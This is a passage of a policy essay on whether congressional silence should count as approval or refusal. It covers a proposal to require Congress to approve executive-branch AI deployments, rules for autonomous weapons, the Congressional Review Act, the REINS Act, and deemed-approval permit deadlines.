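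A request to deploy AI would have to get through the same Congress. Suppose the FBI has a system that finds trafficked children by comparing online adverts with missing-person reports. It is built on a general-purpose model, so the exemption for narrow AI doesn't cover it. Even if nobody in Congress objects to the system, approval could take a year because the leaders have no time for a debate, or because a senator is holding it up to win a concession on farm subsidies. The children it would have found can't lobby for it. By the time Congress approves the system, the model is out of date and the FBI may have to ask again.

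Many people in Washington want the government to deploy AI faster. The R Street Institute's *Congress Must Ensure the Federal Government Has Tools to Deploy Artificial Intelligence* summarises a House hearing at which witnesses said that AI would improve public services and save taxpayers money, and members called for fewer obstacles. In a January 2026 memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and treated moving too slowly as a bigger risk than imperfectly aligned AI. In June, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could adopt the most advanced models quickly. Even *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, Coons and Reed's (2026) summary of a bill that would restrict military AI, argues that progress in China and Russia "demands speed".

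The military argument is weak for most items on O'Keefe's list, because an arms race with China doesn't justify rushing AI into American prosecutions. It is stronger for domestic intelligence, where an agency may be looking for foreign spies or hackers. The argument about better services mostly concerns agencies that the ban wouldn't affect. The trafficking example is harder to answer, because investigations are on the list.

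O'Keefe accepts that the worry about gridlock is reasonable, but doubts that AI could transform the executive without disaster unless Congress supervises it more aggressively. Congress has exercised detailed control before. Early Congresses fixed the number of troops and their daily rations, and members are still closely involved in major defence purchases. CAIRO would give members more expertise, although O'Keefe admits that such resources are "unlikely to wake Congress from its current slumber".

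That reply doesn't solve the problem. If Congress passes no budget, much of the government shuts down and voters complain to both parties. If it ignores a request for an AI system, only the agency and the people the system would have helped are worse off, so members feel much less pressure to act. CAIRO would help members who want to decide but don't understand the technology, though it wouldn't help with those who would rather not vote.

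O'Keefe sets no deadline for a vote and provides no fast procedure. With a guaranteed vote, like the one in the ARTICLE ONE Act, silence could still mean refusal, but a system with majority support could no longer fail just because the leaders never scheduled a vote. O'Keefe also doesn't say what would happen to AI already in use in a protected area when the ban began. Without a transition period, agencies would have to switch it off until Congress acted.

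Gridlock also makes the ban itself hard to pass. The president would have to sign a law limiting presidential power, or Congress would have to override a veto. Until the ban passes, the executive benefits when Congress does not answer.

### Nominees who never get a vote

The title of O'Keefe's article refers to the constitutional rule that the president appoints senior officials with the "Advice and Consent of the Senate". Under this rule, silence blocks a nominee. In 2016 the Senate's Republican majority gave Merrick Garland, President Obama's Supreme Court nominee, no hearing or vote, and the nomination lapsed the following January. Under Senate rules, nominations that the Senate hasn't acted on normally go back to the president when the session ends.

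Confirming a nominee is easier than what O'Keefe proposes, since it takes only a simple majority in one chamber. But a single senator can still cause long delays. Tommy Tuberville held up more than 400 military promotions for much of 2023 to protest the Pentagon's abortion policy. In September 2025 Republicans changed the Senate's rules so that it could confirm many nominees together, and then approved 48 in one vote. Congress might handle a backlog of AI systems the same way, in which case members wouldn't look closely at each system.

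Matthew Stephenson, a Harvard law professor, argued in 2013 that if the Senate fails to act on a nominee for a senior executive post within a reasonable time, its silence should count as tacit consent. In *Can the President Appoint Principal Executive Officers Without a Senate Confirmation Vote?*, an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, he pointed out that the Constitution requires the Senate's consent but doesn't explicitly require a vote. Under his proposal, the Senate could still vote to reject any nominee, but it could no longer block nominees indefinitely by not voting. Stephenson thought this would be useful because senators had stopped dealing with nominations promptly.

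The Constitution's text also counts against Stephenson's argument. A bill becomes law if the president neither signs nor returns it within ten days while Congress is in session, so the framers knew how to give silence an effect, but they put no such deadline in the appointments clause. "Reasonable time" is also vague, and a president who could decide when it had run out would gain a great deal of power. Presidents and senators have also long treated nominations without a vote as failed.

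In 2016, the lawyer Gregory Diskant applied the theory to a real case, arguing in the *Washington Post* that Obama could appoint Garland if the Senate kept refusing to act. Obama didn't try. Two years earlier, in *NLRB v. Noel Canning*, the Supreme Court had let the Senate decide when it was in session, which limited the president's power to fill posts during recesses. The Court added that political opposition in the Senate wouldn't justify an appointment during a very short recess. It didn't rule on tacit consent, but judges who took this view seem unlikely to treat a refusal to vote as consent.

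For AI systems, Congress could avoid the constitutional dispute by stating in the statute what its silence means. Stephenson's argument would still be weaker for these systems than for nominees, because it assumes that a Senate that objects to a nominee can easily vote no. A Congress with 200 technical proposals to review might not know which ones it objects to.

### Going ahead without permission

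An executive that can't get permission may look for a way to act without it. A president whose nominee the Senate has not confirmed can appoint an acting official. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act generally limits this to 210 days, but an acting official may also serve for as long as a nomination for the post is pending in the Senate. If the Senate stays silent, the nominee is blocked but the acting official can stay in the job. A law that let agencies run an AI system while Congress considered it would have the same weakness unless the interim permission ended on a fixed date.

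Another way is to claim an emergency. After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some Americans' international communications without the court orders that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act normally required. The public learned of this only in 2005.

Some rules for military AI include an emergency exception. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons (3000.09) lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive its reviews for an "urgent military need". Basumallik and colleagues explain that the department must now report each waiver to the defence committees within 30 days. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would let only the Secretary of Defense waive its limits on autonomous lethal force, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026). O'Keefe describes no emergency exception. Without one, a president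 facing a real emergency would have to wait for Congress or claim a constitutional power to ignore the ban. A narrow exception that soon expires might be safer.

Calling a deployment a test may be the easiest way around O'Keefe's ban, because testing needs no further permission. The fraud agency could "test" its system on real claimants for two years and pass the best leads to investigators. O'Keefe sees this danger and thinks careful drafting can handle it. A rule could forbid using the output of a test in a real case. An agency could also get around the ban by splitting a general system into several that each look narrow.

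If the rule is only an executive directive, the executive can change it. An expert quoted in Small Wars Journal warns that the Pentagon can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise its directives without asking Congress. Several senators now want to put rules for autonomous weapons into law.

### Three officials and a weapon

Senator Adam Schiff introduced one of these bills, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act of 2026*, in June 2026 (U.S. Senate, 2026). It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend or attack targets, with some exceptions. The checkers are senior defence officials rather than members of Congress.

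Before formal development of a weapon begins, the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must jointly verify that its design meets seven conditions. For example, a commander must be able to keep ultimate control over the use of force, the weapon must break off an attack that it can't complete within its limits on time, area and targets, and lawyers must have reviewed the weapon.

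Three officials must verify the weapon again before the military fields it, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replacing the one for research. By then, the weapon must have gone through realistic tests, including tests of what an enemy might do to it, and its operators must have clear procedures for switching it off.

The bill gives these officials no deadline and doesn't say what happens if one of them never answers. But the Secretary of Defense has to ensure that each weapon has approval before it moves to the next stage, and the officials must verify it jointly, so one official's silence is enough to block a weapon. All three answer to the president, who can replace them or press them to decide. This makes gridlock less likely than in Congress, but it also makes the officials a weaker check.

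The rules for weapons already in use are less strict. The Secretary would have 180 days from the act's effective date to review them and would have to stop using any that did not comply. But the Secretary would have to report the results to Congress only after completing the review, and the bill sets no penalty for finishing late, so a weapon could stay in service while an overdue review continued. The review also would not cover whether the three officials ever approved the weapon. Another section calls for twice-yearly reports with a legal justification for continuing to field non-compliant systems, which is hard to reconcile with an order to stop using them.

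Cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, and systems whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets are exempt from joint approval. Software that drew up a list of people to attack might therefore be exempt if it did not carry out the attack itself.

Coons and Reed's rival bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), needs fewer officials to agree.

| | HALO Act | Coons–Reed bill |
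|---|---|---|
| Before development | Three officials jointly | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering |
| Before fielding | Three officials jointly | The same under secretary, after consulting the Vice Chairman |
| Deadline for the reviewers | None | None |
| Modified weapons | New review if the changes are material | No new review if "substantially similar" |
| How long approval lasts | No fixed limit | Three years |
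| Waiver | None | Updated legal review only, in a conflict or for a compelling national interest |

For some weapons, the Coons–Reed bill also treats silence as consent. It would exempt a weapon that no human continuously monitors from the bill's main requirements if the Secretary has reviewed the weapon and found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The Secretary must notify the congressional defence committees, and the exemption applies if none of them objects within 30 days. The bill would still forbid lethal force without appropriate human judgment. It is odd, though, that the executive could proceed without an answer from the committees on the weapons with the least supervision.

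A single committee could stop the exemption by objecting, which is much easier than passing a law. But this looks like the kind of legislative veto that the Supreme Court rejected in *INS v. Chadha*, so a court might not uphold the objection.

Both bills went to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 8 June 2026, and LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026) lists no later action on the Coons–Reed bill itself. But Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee's draft NDAA, finished on 10 June, largely follows the Coons–Reed bill and includes substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The draft would also write the existing directive's review process into law.

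That draft fell short of 60 votes in July. Senators tried again to bring it up on 27 July, the last action that LegiScan lists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) addressed the leaders of the armed services committees about the bill on 6 October, and the bill's final contents were still unsettled in mid-November. Until Congress passes legislation, the Pentagon can keep approving autonomous weapons under its own directive and waiving the reviews when it sees an urgent need.

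## Silence as consent in congressional review

Congress already reviews federal regulations, with the opposite default to the one O'Keefe proposes for AI systems. Under the Congressional Review Act (CRA) of 1996, an agency sends each new rule to Congress, and the rule stands unless a joint resolution of disapproval becomes law, so silence counts as consent. Cramer (2026), a senator who defends the act, quotes its sponsors' promise that if the public's concerns about a rule were serious enough, "Congress can stop the rule". Congress has done so 43 times, always with the president's signature.

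### One rule, several clocks

The act has several 60-day periods, which start at different times and count days differently, though people often speak of a single "60-day window".

Before any rule can take effect, the agency must send it to both houses of Congress and to GAO. Most rules face no further delay under the act. A *major* rule, usually one with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, must also wait 60 calendar days after Congress receives it or the Federal Register publishes it, whichever is later. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2021) explains that the wait ends early if either house votes down a disapproval resolution, and the rule can then take effect on its own start date.

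Members have a separate period of 60 days from receipt to introduce a resolution, not counting any break of more than three days. The Senate has 60 of its own session days to use a fast procedure. After 20 calendar days, 30 senators can take the resolution from a committee that hasn't acted. Nobody can filibuster it, so a simple majority is enough. The House has no such procedure, and its leaders can keep a resolution from reaching a vote. Since both chambers are often away, these periods usually last months, and a major rule may be in force long before they end.

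If Congress adjourns for the year before the 60 working days are up, both periods start again in full on the 15th working day of the next session. This carry-over happens every year, although people associate it with a change of president. In *August 19, 2025, Is Estimated to Be the Beginning...* (2026), the Congressional Research Service estimated which rules would get a second window in 2026. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *After Midnight* points out that agencies can't be sure of the cutoff date beforehand, because it depends on when Congress adjourns.

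| Clock | Starts when | Length | When it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay for major rules | Congress has the rule and the Federal Register has published it | 60 calendar days | The rule can take effect |
| Introducing a resolution | Congress receives the rule | 60 days, not counting long breaks | Opponents need an ordinary bill |
| Fast procedure in the Senate | Congress has the rule and the Federal Register has published it | 60 Senate session days | Senators can filibuster |
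| Carry-over | 15th working day of the next session | Both of the periods above, in full | As above |

Suppose that on 1 September 2028 an outgoing administration publishes a major rule letting an AI system decide disability claims, and Congress receives it the same day. The rule can take effect on 31 October. Congress will probably adjourn before it has met for 60 more days, so the new Congress would get a full period to disapprove the rule early in 2029. If it passes a resolution of disapproval in April and the new president signs it, the law treats the rule as never having had any effect, even though the system has been deciding claims for five months. The agency would have to work out what to do about those claims.

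A disapproval also bars the agency from issuing a rule that is "substantially the same", unless a later law authorises it. The ban has no time limit, and its reach is uncertain. *The Congressional Review Act in 2025* (Hart-Curran, 2026) describes the first court ruling on it, from August 2025. Congress had rejected a long set of telecoms privacy rules in 2017, and the Federal Communications Commission later reissued a changed version of the part about data breaches. Two of the three appeals judges allowed this because they compared the new rule with the whole of the old one. The dissenting judge compared only the sections on data breaches and found the changes trivial. By the majority's reasoning, the agency in the disability example could probably bring back a small part of its rule, but by the dissenter's, it would have to change that part substantially.

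Agencies often get the 60-day delay for major rules wrong. GAO's *Congressional Review Act* (2026) examined the 462 major rules issued during President Biden's term. For 119 of them, the agency set a start date within the 60 days without claiming an exception. Forty-three of these allowed less than 30 days, and Congress received some of them only after they were due to take effect. This is partly due to confusion, since the act doesn't define receipt and both chambers still require paper copies. The Energy Department therefore sometimes allows 75 days to be safe. But an agency also risks little by cutting the delay short, because the act bars courts from reviewing compliance with it and, as Hart-Curran notes, judges have generally accepted that bar.

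### Thirty years of disapprovals

GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act* lists every disapproval enacted since 1996, the latest in April 2026. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) separates those that used the normal window after a change of president from the rest. Together they give this record:

| Signed in | Disapprovals | Of which in the normal window after a change of president |
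|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1 | 1 |
| 2017–2018 | 16 | 14 |
| 2021 | 3 | 3 |
| 2025–April 2026 | 23 | 13 |
| Total | 43 | 31 |

The other twelve don't show Congress restraining a sitting president either. Eleven cancelled the actions of an earlier administration. The twelfth, in 2017, overturned an arbitration rule that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had issued that July with considerable independence from the White House.

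Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act* counts 17 vetoed resolutions up to December 2025 (five under Obama, one under Trump and eleven under Biden), none of which repealed a rule. Because overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote, the act has been nearly useless against the administration that writes the rule. It mainly helps a new president whose party controls Congress undo rules from a predecessor's last months in office.

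Agencies issue thousands of rules a year. Even at 2,000 a year, they would have issued 60,000 in thirty years, and Congress has overturned about one in every 1,400 of those. This doesn't show that Congress approved of the rest, or even that anyone there read them. The count of overturned rules also leaves out those that agencies changed or hurried because of the act. An article in The Regulatory Review describes how the Biden administration finished its most important rules early in 2024, including limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles and power plants, so that they fell outside the carry-over. The article's main author ran the White House office that managed this timing and may be inclined to judge it favorably, but the major priorities did escape the carry-over.

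Five of the 13 rules that Congress overturned through the normal carry-over in 2025 had come out late because of lawsuits. Campaign groups had sued to force agencies to issue the rules, and courts had set deadlines near the end of Biden's term. Congress overturned the rules within months, and the ban on similar rules now applies.

The next Congress will probably produce more vetoes. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Implications of the Midterms for the Congressional Review Act* (2026), the act's role will change as Democrats take control of Congress. They will be able to pass resolutions against the Trump administration's rules, but few are likely to become law before 2029. Republicans still have a few weeks to use the act. A resolution against California's pollution standards for ships at berth was on the Senate's schedule for 2 December 2026, according to Newsroom America.

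### Rules that Congress never received

If an agency never submits a rule, the review window never opens, so it can't close. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains how Congress has used this. A member asks GAO whether an old memo, plan or order counts as a rule. If GAO agrees, both houses treat the date of its opinion as the date of submission, and the review window opens. Agencies can also submit old actions taken under previous leadership. In April 2026 Congress used the act to cancel the Interior Department's January 2023 ban on mining in part of northern Minnesota.

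The centre advises agencies that want to protect their guidance and orders to send them to Congress promptly. The open-ended window acts as a kind of penalty default, since an agency that doesn't submit a document never gets the protection of Congress's silence. But the penalty falls mostly on other people. The officials who didn't submit a land-use plan in 2005 have probably left, while companies with oil and gas leases under it may now have to defend those leases in court.

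Opponents of a rule have to decide when to start the review window by asking GAO for an opinion. The Regulatory Review's *Getting the Most Out of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) reports that Democrats obtained ten GAO opinions on actions of the second Trump administration, and that GAO found seven of the actions to be rules. Only one resolution got a full vote, and it failed in the Senate by 50 to 50. The article argues that asking early was mostly a mistake, because the window then runs out while the president can still veto. A party that waits until it holds Congress and the presidency can start the window then and overturn the rule. But waiting leaves the rule in force for years and gives up the chance to make the other party vote on it in public.

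The same tactic has now been used in AI policy. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era export control. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO found in May 2026 that this announcement was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. GAO's decision, reproduced by Congress.wiki (2026), records the department's view that the original rule stays on the books until it is formally removed. Under GAO's finding, Congress could vote against the decision not to enforce the rule, but the resolution would go to the president whose administration made that decision.

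Most government uses of AI would probably fall outside the act, because it excludes agency management, decisions about a single case, and internal procedures that don't substantially affect outsiders. It also doesn't apply to presidential orders. If the fraud agency announced that a match by its AI system was enough to suspend anybody's benefits, that policy could well count as a rule. Pooling the records of 40,000 people for one investigation probably wouldn't count, nor would buying the system.

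GAO's view of what counts as a rule isn't final. In 2025 Congress used the Congressional Review Act to cancel three federal permissions for California's vehicle standards, although GAO and the Senate parliamentarian had both concluded that the permissions weren't rules. A majority in Congress can therefore widen its review power by treating more actions as rules, as long as the president agrees.

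### Arms sales and national emergencies

Two other review windows cover matters where presidents care more about speed. Since the *Chadha* decision of 1983, Congress has been able to act in either window only through a resolution that the president can veto.

The government must notify Congress before it makes a large arms deal. Congress normally has 30 days to object, or 15 if the buyer is a NATO member or one of a few other close allies. If no resolution blocking the sale becomes law in that time, the sale can proceed, though Congress can still pass a law against it until the weapons are delivered.

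Two sales to Saudi Arabia show what changed once the president could veto a resolution blocking an arms sale. In 1981, when both houses could still block a sale without the president, the House voted 301 to 111 against selling radar planes. President Reagan needed half the Senate to save the sale, and he won 52 to 48. In 1986, both houses voted by large majorities against a sale of missiles. Reagan vetoed the resolution, and the Senate voted 66 to 34 to override, one vote short. With only 34 senators on his side, he would have lost under the old rule. The opposition still had some effect, because Reagan had dropped shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the sale to win votes.

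A president can also skip the review window by declaring that an emergency requires the sale. The Trump administration did this in May 2019 for 22 deals worth about $8 billion, mostly with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Congress passed three resolutions against some of them, Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. As of 2025, Congress had never stopped an arms sale with a resolution of disapproval.

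Informal pressure has worked better than formal votes. By custom, the State Department shows a proposed arms sale to the leaders of the foreign affairs committees before sending the formal notice, and for years it usually waited if one of them objected. This gave a single member more power than a majority of both houses has under the statute. But the custom was not binding, and in February 2025 the administration went ahead with sales to Israel despite such an objection in the House.

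The National Emergencies Act also has a fast procedure for resolutions to end an emergency. A committee gets 15 calendar days to report a resolution, and the chamber should vote within three days after that. After Trump vetoed the first of the 2019 resolutions against the border emergency, the House voted 248 to 181 to override, well short of the two-thirds required.

Congress has ended only one emergency this way, the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023. The Biden administration opposed the resolution, but it already planned to end the emergency a month later, and Biden signed it. He could have prevented it with a veto, so the case doesn't clearly show Congress stopping an emergency against a president's wishes.

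A chamber of Congress can avoid even a fixed deadline for a vote by changing how it counts days. In March 2025 House Republicans adopted a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count as calendar days for resolutions against the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada and Mexico, so the committee's 15-day deadline couldn't expire that year. In April the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the Canadian part of the emergency, but the House didn't have to respond. A chamber could avoid the votes guaranteed by the ARTICLE ONE Act in the same way, because the Constitution lets each house set its own procedures. Under that act, though, an emergency would end if a chamber avoided the vote, so the president's allies would have less reason to do so.

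### Requiring a yes

The REINS Act (Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny) would reverse the default for major rules. After an agency sent a rule to Congress, the rule could take effect only if a resolution approving it passed both houses and became law within 70 working days. No filibuster could delay the vote. In an emergency, the president could put a rule into force for 90 days while Congress considered it.

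Supporters argue that Congress passes vague laws and leaves the expensive choices to officials whom voters can't remove. The Washington Examiner's *How Congress can claw back its oversight power* (2026) criticizes Congress for handing its responsibilities to "unelected bureaucrats" for decades. The REINS Act would make members take public responsibility for the results. The supporters' best evidence is the record of the current act. If opponents need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto, a rule can survive even though most elected members reject it.

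Opponents reply that Congress couldn't keep up and that its silence could repeal laws. GAO's 462 major rules in four years average more than two a week, and many carry out duties that an earlier Congress imposed by statute. If a law orders an agency to limit lead in drinking water, one chamber could defeat that law by not voting on the agency's limit, although repealing it openly would take both chambers and the president. Some opponents also make the weaker argument that this is the one-house veto that *Chadha* forbade. But Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, suggested in a 1984 lecture that Congress could lawfully regain much of its lost veto by requiring a new statute to confirm each rule.

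The workload objection depends on how Congress would vote. A majority that trusts the president could approve rules in quick succession with little debate, and its supervision would be no closer than it is now. The bill would matter most when the parties share power. From January 2027, it would let a Democratic House or Senate block every major rule from the Trump administration. The bill's mostly Republican supporters might find this harder to accept than the principle behind the bill.

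The House passed versions of the REINS Act in 2011, 2013, 2015, 2017 and 2023, but the Senate never did. Members reintroduced it in 2025, and an attempt to add a version to that year's large budget law failed. The current bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January.

O'Keefe's proposal for AI resembles the REINS Act without the guaranteed vote. The proposal's list of protected uses would probably produce far fewer than 115 requests a year, at least if each request covers a large system. The comparison with lead limits still applies to AI that an agency needs to carry out a law, because Congress could weaken the law by doing nothing, without having to vote against it.

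### A waiver for an autonomous weapon

For autonomous weapons, Congress requires only that the Pentagon notify the defence committees when it waives its directive, which is a weaker check than a review window. The notice is due "not later than 30 days after the date on which the waiver is issued", according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The notice must describe the weapon and give the reason for the waiver and its expected duration.

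Suppose that on 1 March the Deputy Secretary waives the usual reviews for a system that picks out and shoots down drones near an overseas base. The waiver is meant to last six months. Three possible rules would treat it very differently:

| Rule | On 10 March | On 31 March | If Congress never responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice within 30 days afterwards (current law) | The system may be running, and the committees may not know | The notice is due | The system keeps running |
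| Notice on 1 March, then a 30-day wait | The committees know, and the system is off | The system may start | The system runs |
| Approval by both houses | The system is off | The system is off unless Congress has acted | The system stays off |

Current law isn't really default-allow, because the Pentagon doesn't ask Congress for approval. Congress gets information it can use later, in a hearing or in the next budget. A waiting period would let the committees ask, before the system is switched on, how it tells a hostile drone from a civilian aircraft. The history of arms sales suggests they might get changes but still couldn't stop a determined president. Congress could block the system by doing nothing only if the law required its approval.

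But the directive allows waivers for urgent military needs, and if drones attack the base on 10 March, either of the stricter rules could lead to deaths. This is a strong argument for letting the system start at once, but it doesn't justify waiting a month to tell Congress. The officials who asked for the waiver had to explain why they needed it, so they could send the committees that explanation the same day, with secret details in a classified annex. This would make the notice much more useful without delaying the defence of the base.

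Congress may also hear nothing when the six months end. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the law doesn't require an update if the Pentagon extends a waiver beyond the expected period. They recommend requiring one, along with regular reports on waivers that have no end date. A separate law requires annual reports on autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, but a waiver from an earlier year might not appear in them. The drone system could therefore keep running for years under a waiver that was granted as urgent and reported to Congress only once.

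Section 1513 of the House's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would order the Pentagon to rewrite its rules for autonomous weapons and for AI that influences decisions about using force. The Pentagon would have a year to do so, according to Basumallik and colleagues. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 had already ordered an update of the main directive within 90 days. Under the subcommittee's text of May 2026, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the Secretary would not have to "suspend or terminate any ongoing operations, activities, or programs" while the update is pending.

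Such a clause is reasonable, because without it somebody might argue that every existing system, including those that protect troops, had to stop while officials wrote the new policy. It also doesn't authorise anything that another law forbids. But it lets the Pentagon benefit from its own delay. If the new policy takes three years instead of one, this section won't require any existing programme to stop in the meantime, however badly it would do under that policy. Congress would at least see the delay, because the Pentagon would have to send it an interim report after 180 days and further reports twice a year until the end of 2032.

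Section 1513 is not law and depends on a defence bill that Congress had not finished by mid-November. If negotiators keep the continuation clause, they could limit it to the year the Pentagon has for the update. After that, a programme would need either a review under the new policy or a named official's signed decision to let it continue without one.

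## Silence as consent in permit deadlines and shot clocks

When Congress reviews a regulation, its silence lets the executive go ahead. Permit law often has the same default, but the applicant is a citizen or a company, and the state has to answer. If the office misses its deadline, the law treats the permit as granted, which lawyers call *deemed approval*. The usual argument for this rule is that a business waiting for a licence loses money every week, while the office loses nothing by delaying.

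### From a complete application to an automatic grant

Under the Minnesota Statutes' *Time Limitation* section (2017), a state agency has 60 days to take final action on a licence application, starting when the application is complete. Suppose a bakery applies on 1 March but leaves out a required floor plan, which it sends on 20 March. The 60 days run from 20 March to 19 May. If the agency hasn't taken final action by then, the bakery gets its licence.

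The agency can prevent this by explaining in a letter how much longer it needs, and that it needs the time to prevent serious harm to public health, safety or welfare, or to meet a state or federal requirement. The statute doesn't limit the length of the extension, and the bakery can't challenge it in court. A board that meets only periodically gets 60 days from its first meeting after the application arrives. An agency that watches its deadlines can therefore nearly always avoid an automatic grant, so automatic grants happen mainly when an agency has lost or forgotten an application. Even then, the agency can later suspend or revoke the licence if the bakery breaks the rules.

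Hawaii lets each agency set its own deadline, but only some reasons for silence extend it. Under the Hawaii State Legislature's *Maximum time period for business or development-related permits, licenses, or approvals*, a delay doesn't result in approval if too few members attended the board's regular meeting. If that happens again on the same application, the board gets more time only if everyone involved agrees. A national disaster, a state emergency or a strike can also extend the deadline. The statute doesn't list overload as a reason, although an agency can allow for its workload when it sets the deadline.

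California's Permit Streamlining Act of 1977 covers construction projects. If a local agency doesn't tell the applicant within 30 days whether the application is complete, the application counts as complete. If the project is exempt from environmental review, the agency has 60 days from the exemption decision to approve or refuse it. The agency and the applicant can agree in writing to extend that deadline once, by up to 90 days.

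| | Minnesota | Hawaii | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | State licences | Business and development permits | Construction projects |
| Deadline | 60 days | Each agency sets its own | 60 days if exempt from environmental review |
| What can delay the grant | A letter from the agency | One meeting without a quorum, a disaster, an emergency or a strike | The applicant's consent, or a missing public notice |
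| Main exclusions | Applications that need a public hearing or an environmental study | Permits under federal programmes, the utilities commission, counties that opt out | Legislative decisions such as rezoning |

The exclusions mostly protect people other than the applicant. Neighbours can object at a public hearing, and an automatic grant could come before they had spoken. When Hawaii issues a permit under a federal programme, federal law sets the standards, and the state presumably can't waive them by missing a deadline. The utilities commission sets prices for customers who take no part in the application.

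### Neighbours who never heard

Courts have added to these limits. In 1999 Thomas Mahon applied to build a house on each of two adjacent lots in Montara, California. County staff approved the designs, then withdrew the approvals because nobody had mailed a notice to the neighbours. When the neighbours found out, they complained that the houses were too big. The applications went back and forth between county bodies until 2004, when Mahon's new lawyer argued that the 60 days had run out long before and that the law therefore treated both houses as approved.

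In *Mahon v. County of San Mateo* (2006), the California Court of Appeal rejected a claim that a county had approved houses by failing to act in time. The state's Permit Streamlining Act allows deemed approval only after the "public notice required by law", and the county's notices had described the houses without warning that they would be approved if the county did not act.

The act had no notice condition at first. In a 1986 case, the city of Ojai tried to avoid an automatic approval on the grounds that the neighbours had received no notice or hearing. The court wouldn't let the city benefit from its own failure to notify them, and the developer won. The legislature added the condition the next year. In 1989 another court found the older version unconstitutional insofar as it allowed projects to be approved without notice and a hearing for affected landowners.

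Mahon objected that a county could now avoid every automatic approval by leaving the warning out of its notices. The court replied that applicants can send the notice themselves if they tell the agency seven days ahead. The agency then has 60 days from the notice to decide. The court thought this a small burden for a large benefit, though Mahon's objection has some force, because an applicant without a lawyer may not know about the extra step. But the step also solves the problem of lost requests, because an agency can hardly overlook an application when the applicant has just told it that the application will soon be approved automatically.

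The notice is useful only if neighbours can do something about the permit. In *Brisson Stone LLC, Allan Brisson and Michael Brisson v. Town of Monkton* (2016), the Vermont Supreme Court considered a company's plan to blast rock and crush it into gravel. Vermont automatically approves an application if the local board does not issue a decision within 45 days of closing its hearing. Monkton's board opened the hearing in April 2012, continued it several times, closed it in January 2013 and issued a written refusal 35 days later. The applicants argued that the hearing had ended earlier and that they already had their permit.

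The court didn't decide when the 45 days began. It ruled that Claudia Orlandi, who owned the land next door, could appeal on the merits even if the board's silence counted as approval of the quarry. The applicants then lost on the merits, because the town's zoning allowed extracting natural gravel but not making it by blasting ledge rock. In the court's view, deemed approval protects applicants from "protracted deliberations" by producing a final decision that somebody can appeal. So in Vermont, a board's silence ends the applicant's wait for its decision, but a court may still have to decide whether the project is lawful.

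### Clocks for phone masts

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 requires local governments to act on applications for wireless equipment "within a reasonable period of time", but doesn't say how long that is. If a government takes too long, the company can sue. By 2009 the wireless industry counted more than 3,300 pending applications, about 760 of them over a year old. That year the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set deadlines, which people in the industry call *shot clocks*. In 2018 it added shorter ones for small cells, the compact antennas that companies put on lampposts and utility poles.

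If a local government misses one of these deadlines, a court presumes that it took unreasonably long. The local government can argue in response that the site was unusually difficult or that it was working on the application in good faith. The missed deadline doesn't itself grant a permit, so the company still needs a judge's order before it can build.

Companies get a stronger remedy for small changes to existing sites. Under section 6409(a) of the Spectrum Act of 2012, a local government "may not deny, and shall approve" a change that doesn't substantially alter a tower's dimensions. The statute sets no deadline, but the FCC's 2014 rules set one of 60 days. If that time passes without a decision, the request counts as granted once the company notifies the local government in writing.

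| Request | Deadline | If the local government misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Minor change to an existing site | 60 days | Automatic grant, once the company gives notice |
| Small cell on an existing structure | 60 days | Lawsuit, with a presumption for the company |
| Small cell on a new structure | 90 days | Lawsuit, with a presumption for the company |
| Larger equipment on an existing structure | 90 days | Lawsuit, with a presumption for the company |
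| New tower | 150 days | Lawsuit, with a presumption for the company |

The automatic grant makes sense for minor changes because Congress already requires local governments to approve them. Few of these requests deserve a refusal, so silence does little harm. Cities and the FCC have instead disputed which changes count as minor. In *League of California Cities v. FCC*, a federal appeals court rejected the FCC's view that "concealed" and "stealth" equipment meant the same thing. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that local governments can now treat more changes as substantial and refuse them.

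Courts have mostly upheld the deadlines. In *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013), the Supreme Court deferred to the FCC's reading of its own powers, which left the 2009 deadlines in place. In *Montgomery County v. FCC* (2015), a federal appeals court upheld the automatic grant, reasoning that it didn't force local officials to do anything because the federal rule granted the request without them. In *City of Portland v. United States* (2020), another appeals court upheld the 2018 deadlines and rejected the wireless companies' argument that the FCC should have made grants automatic when those deadlines were missed.

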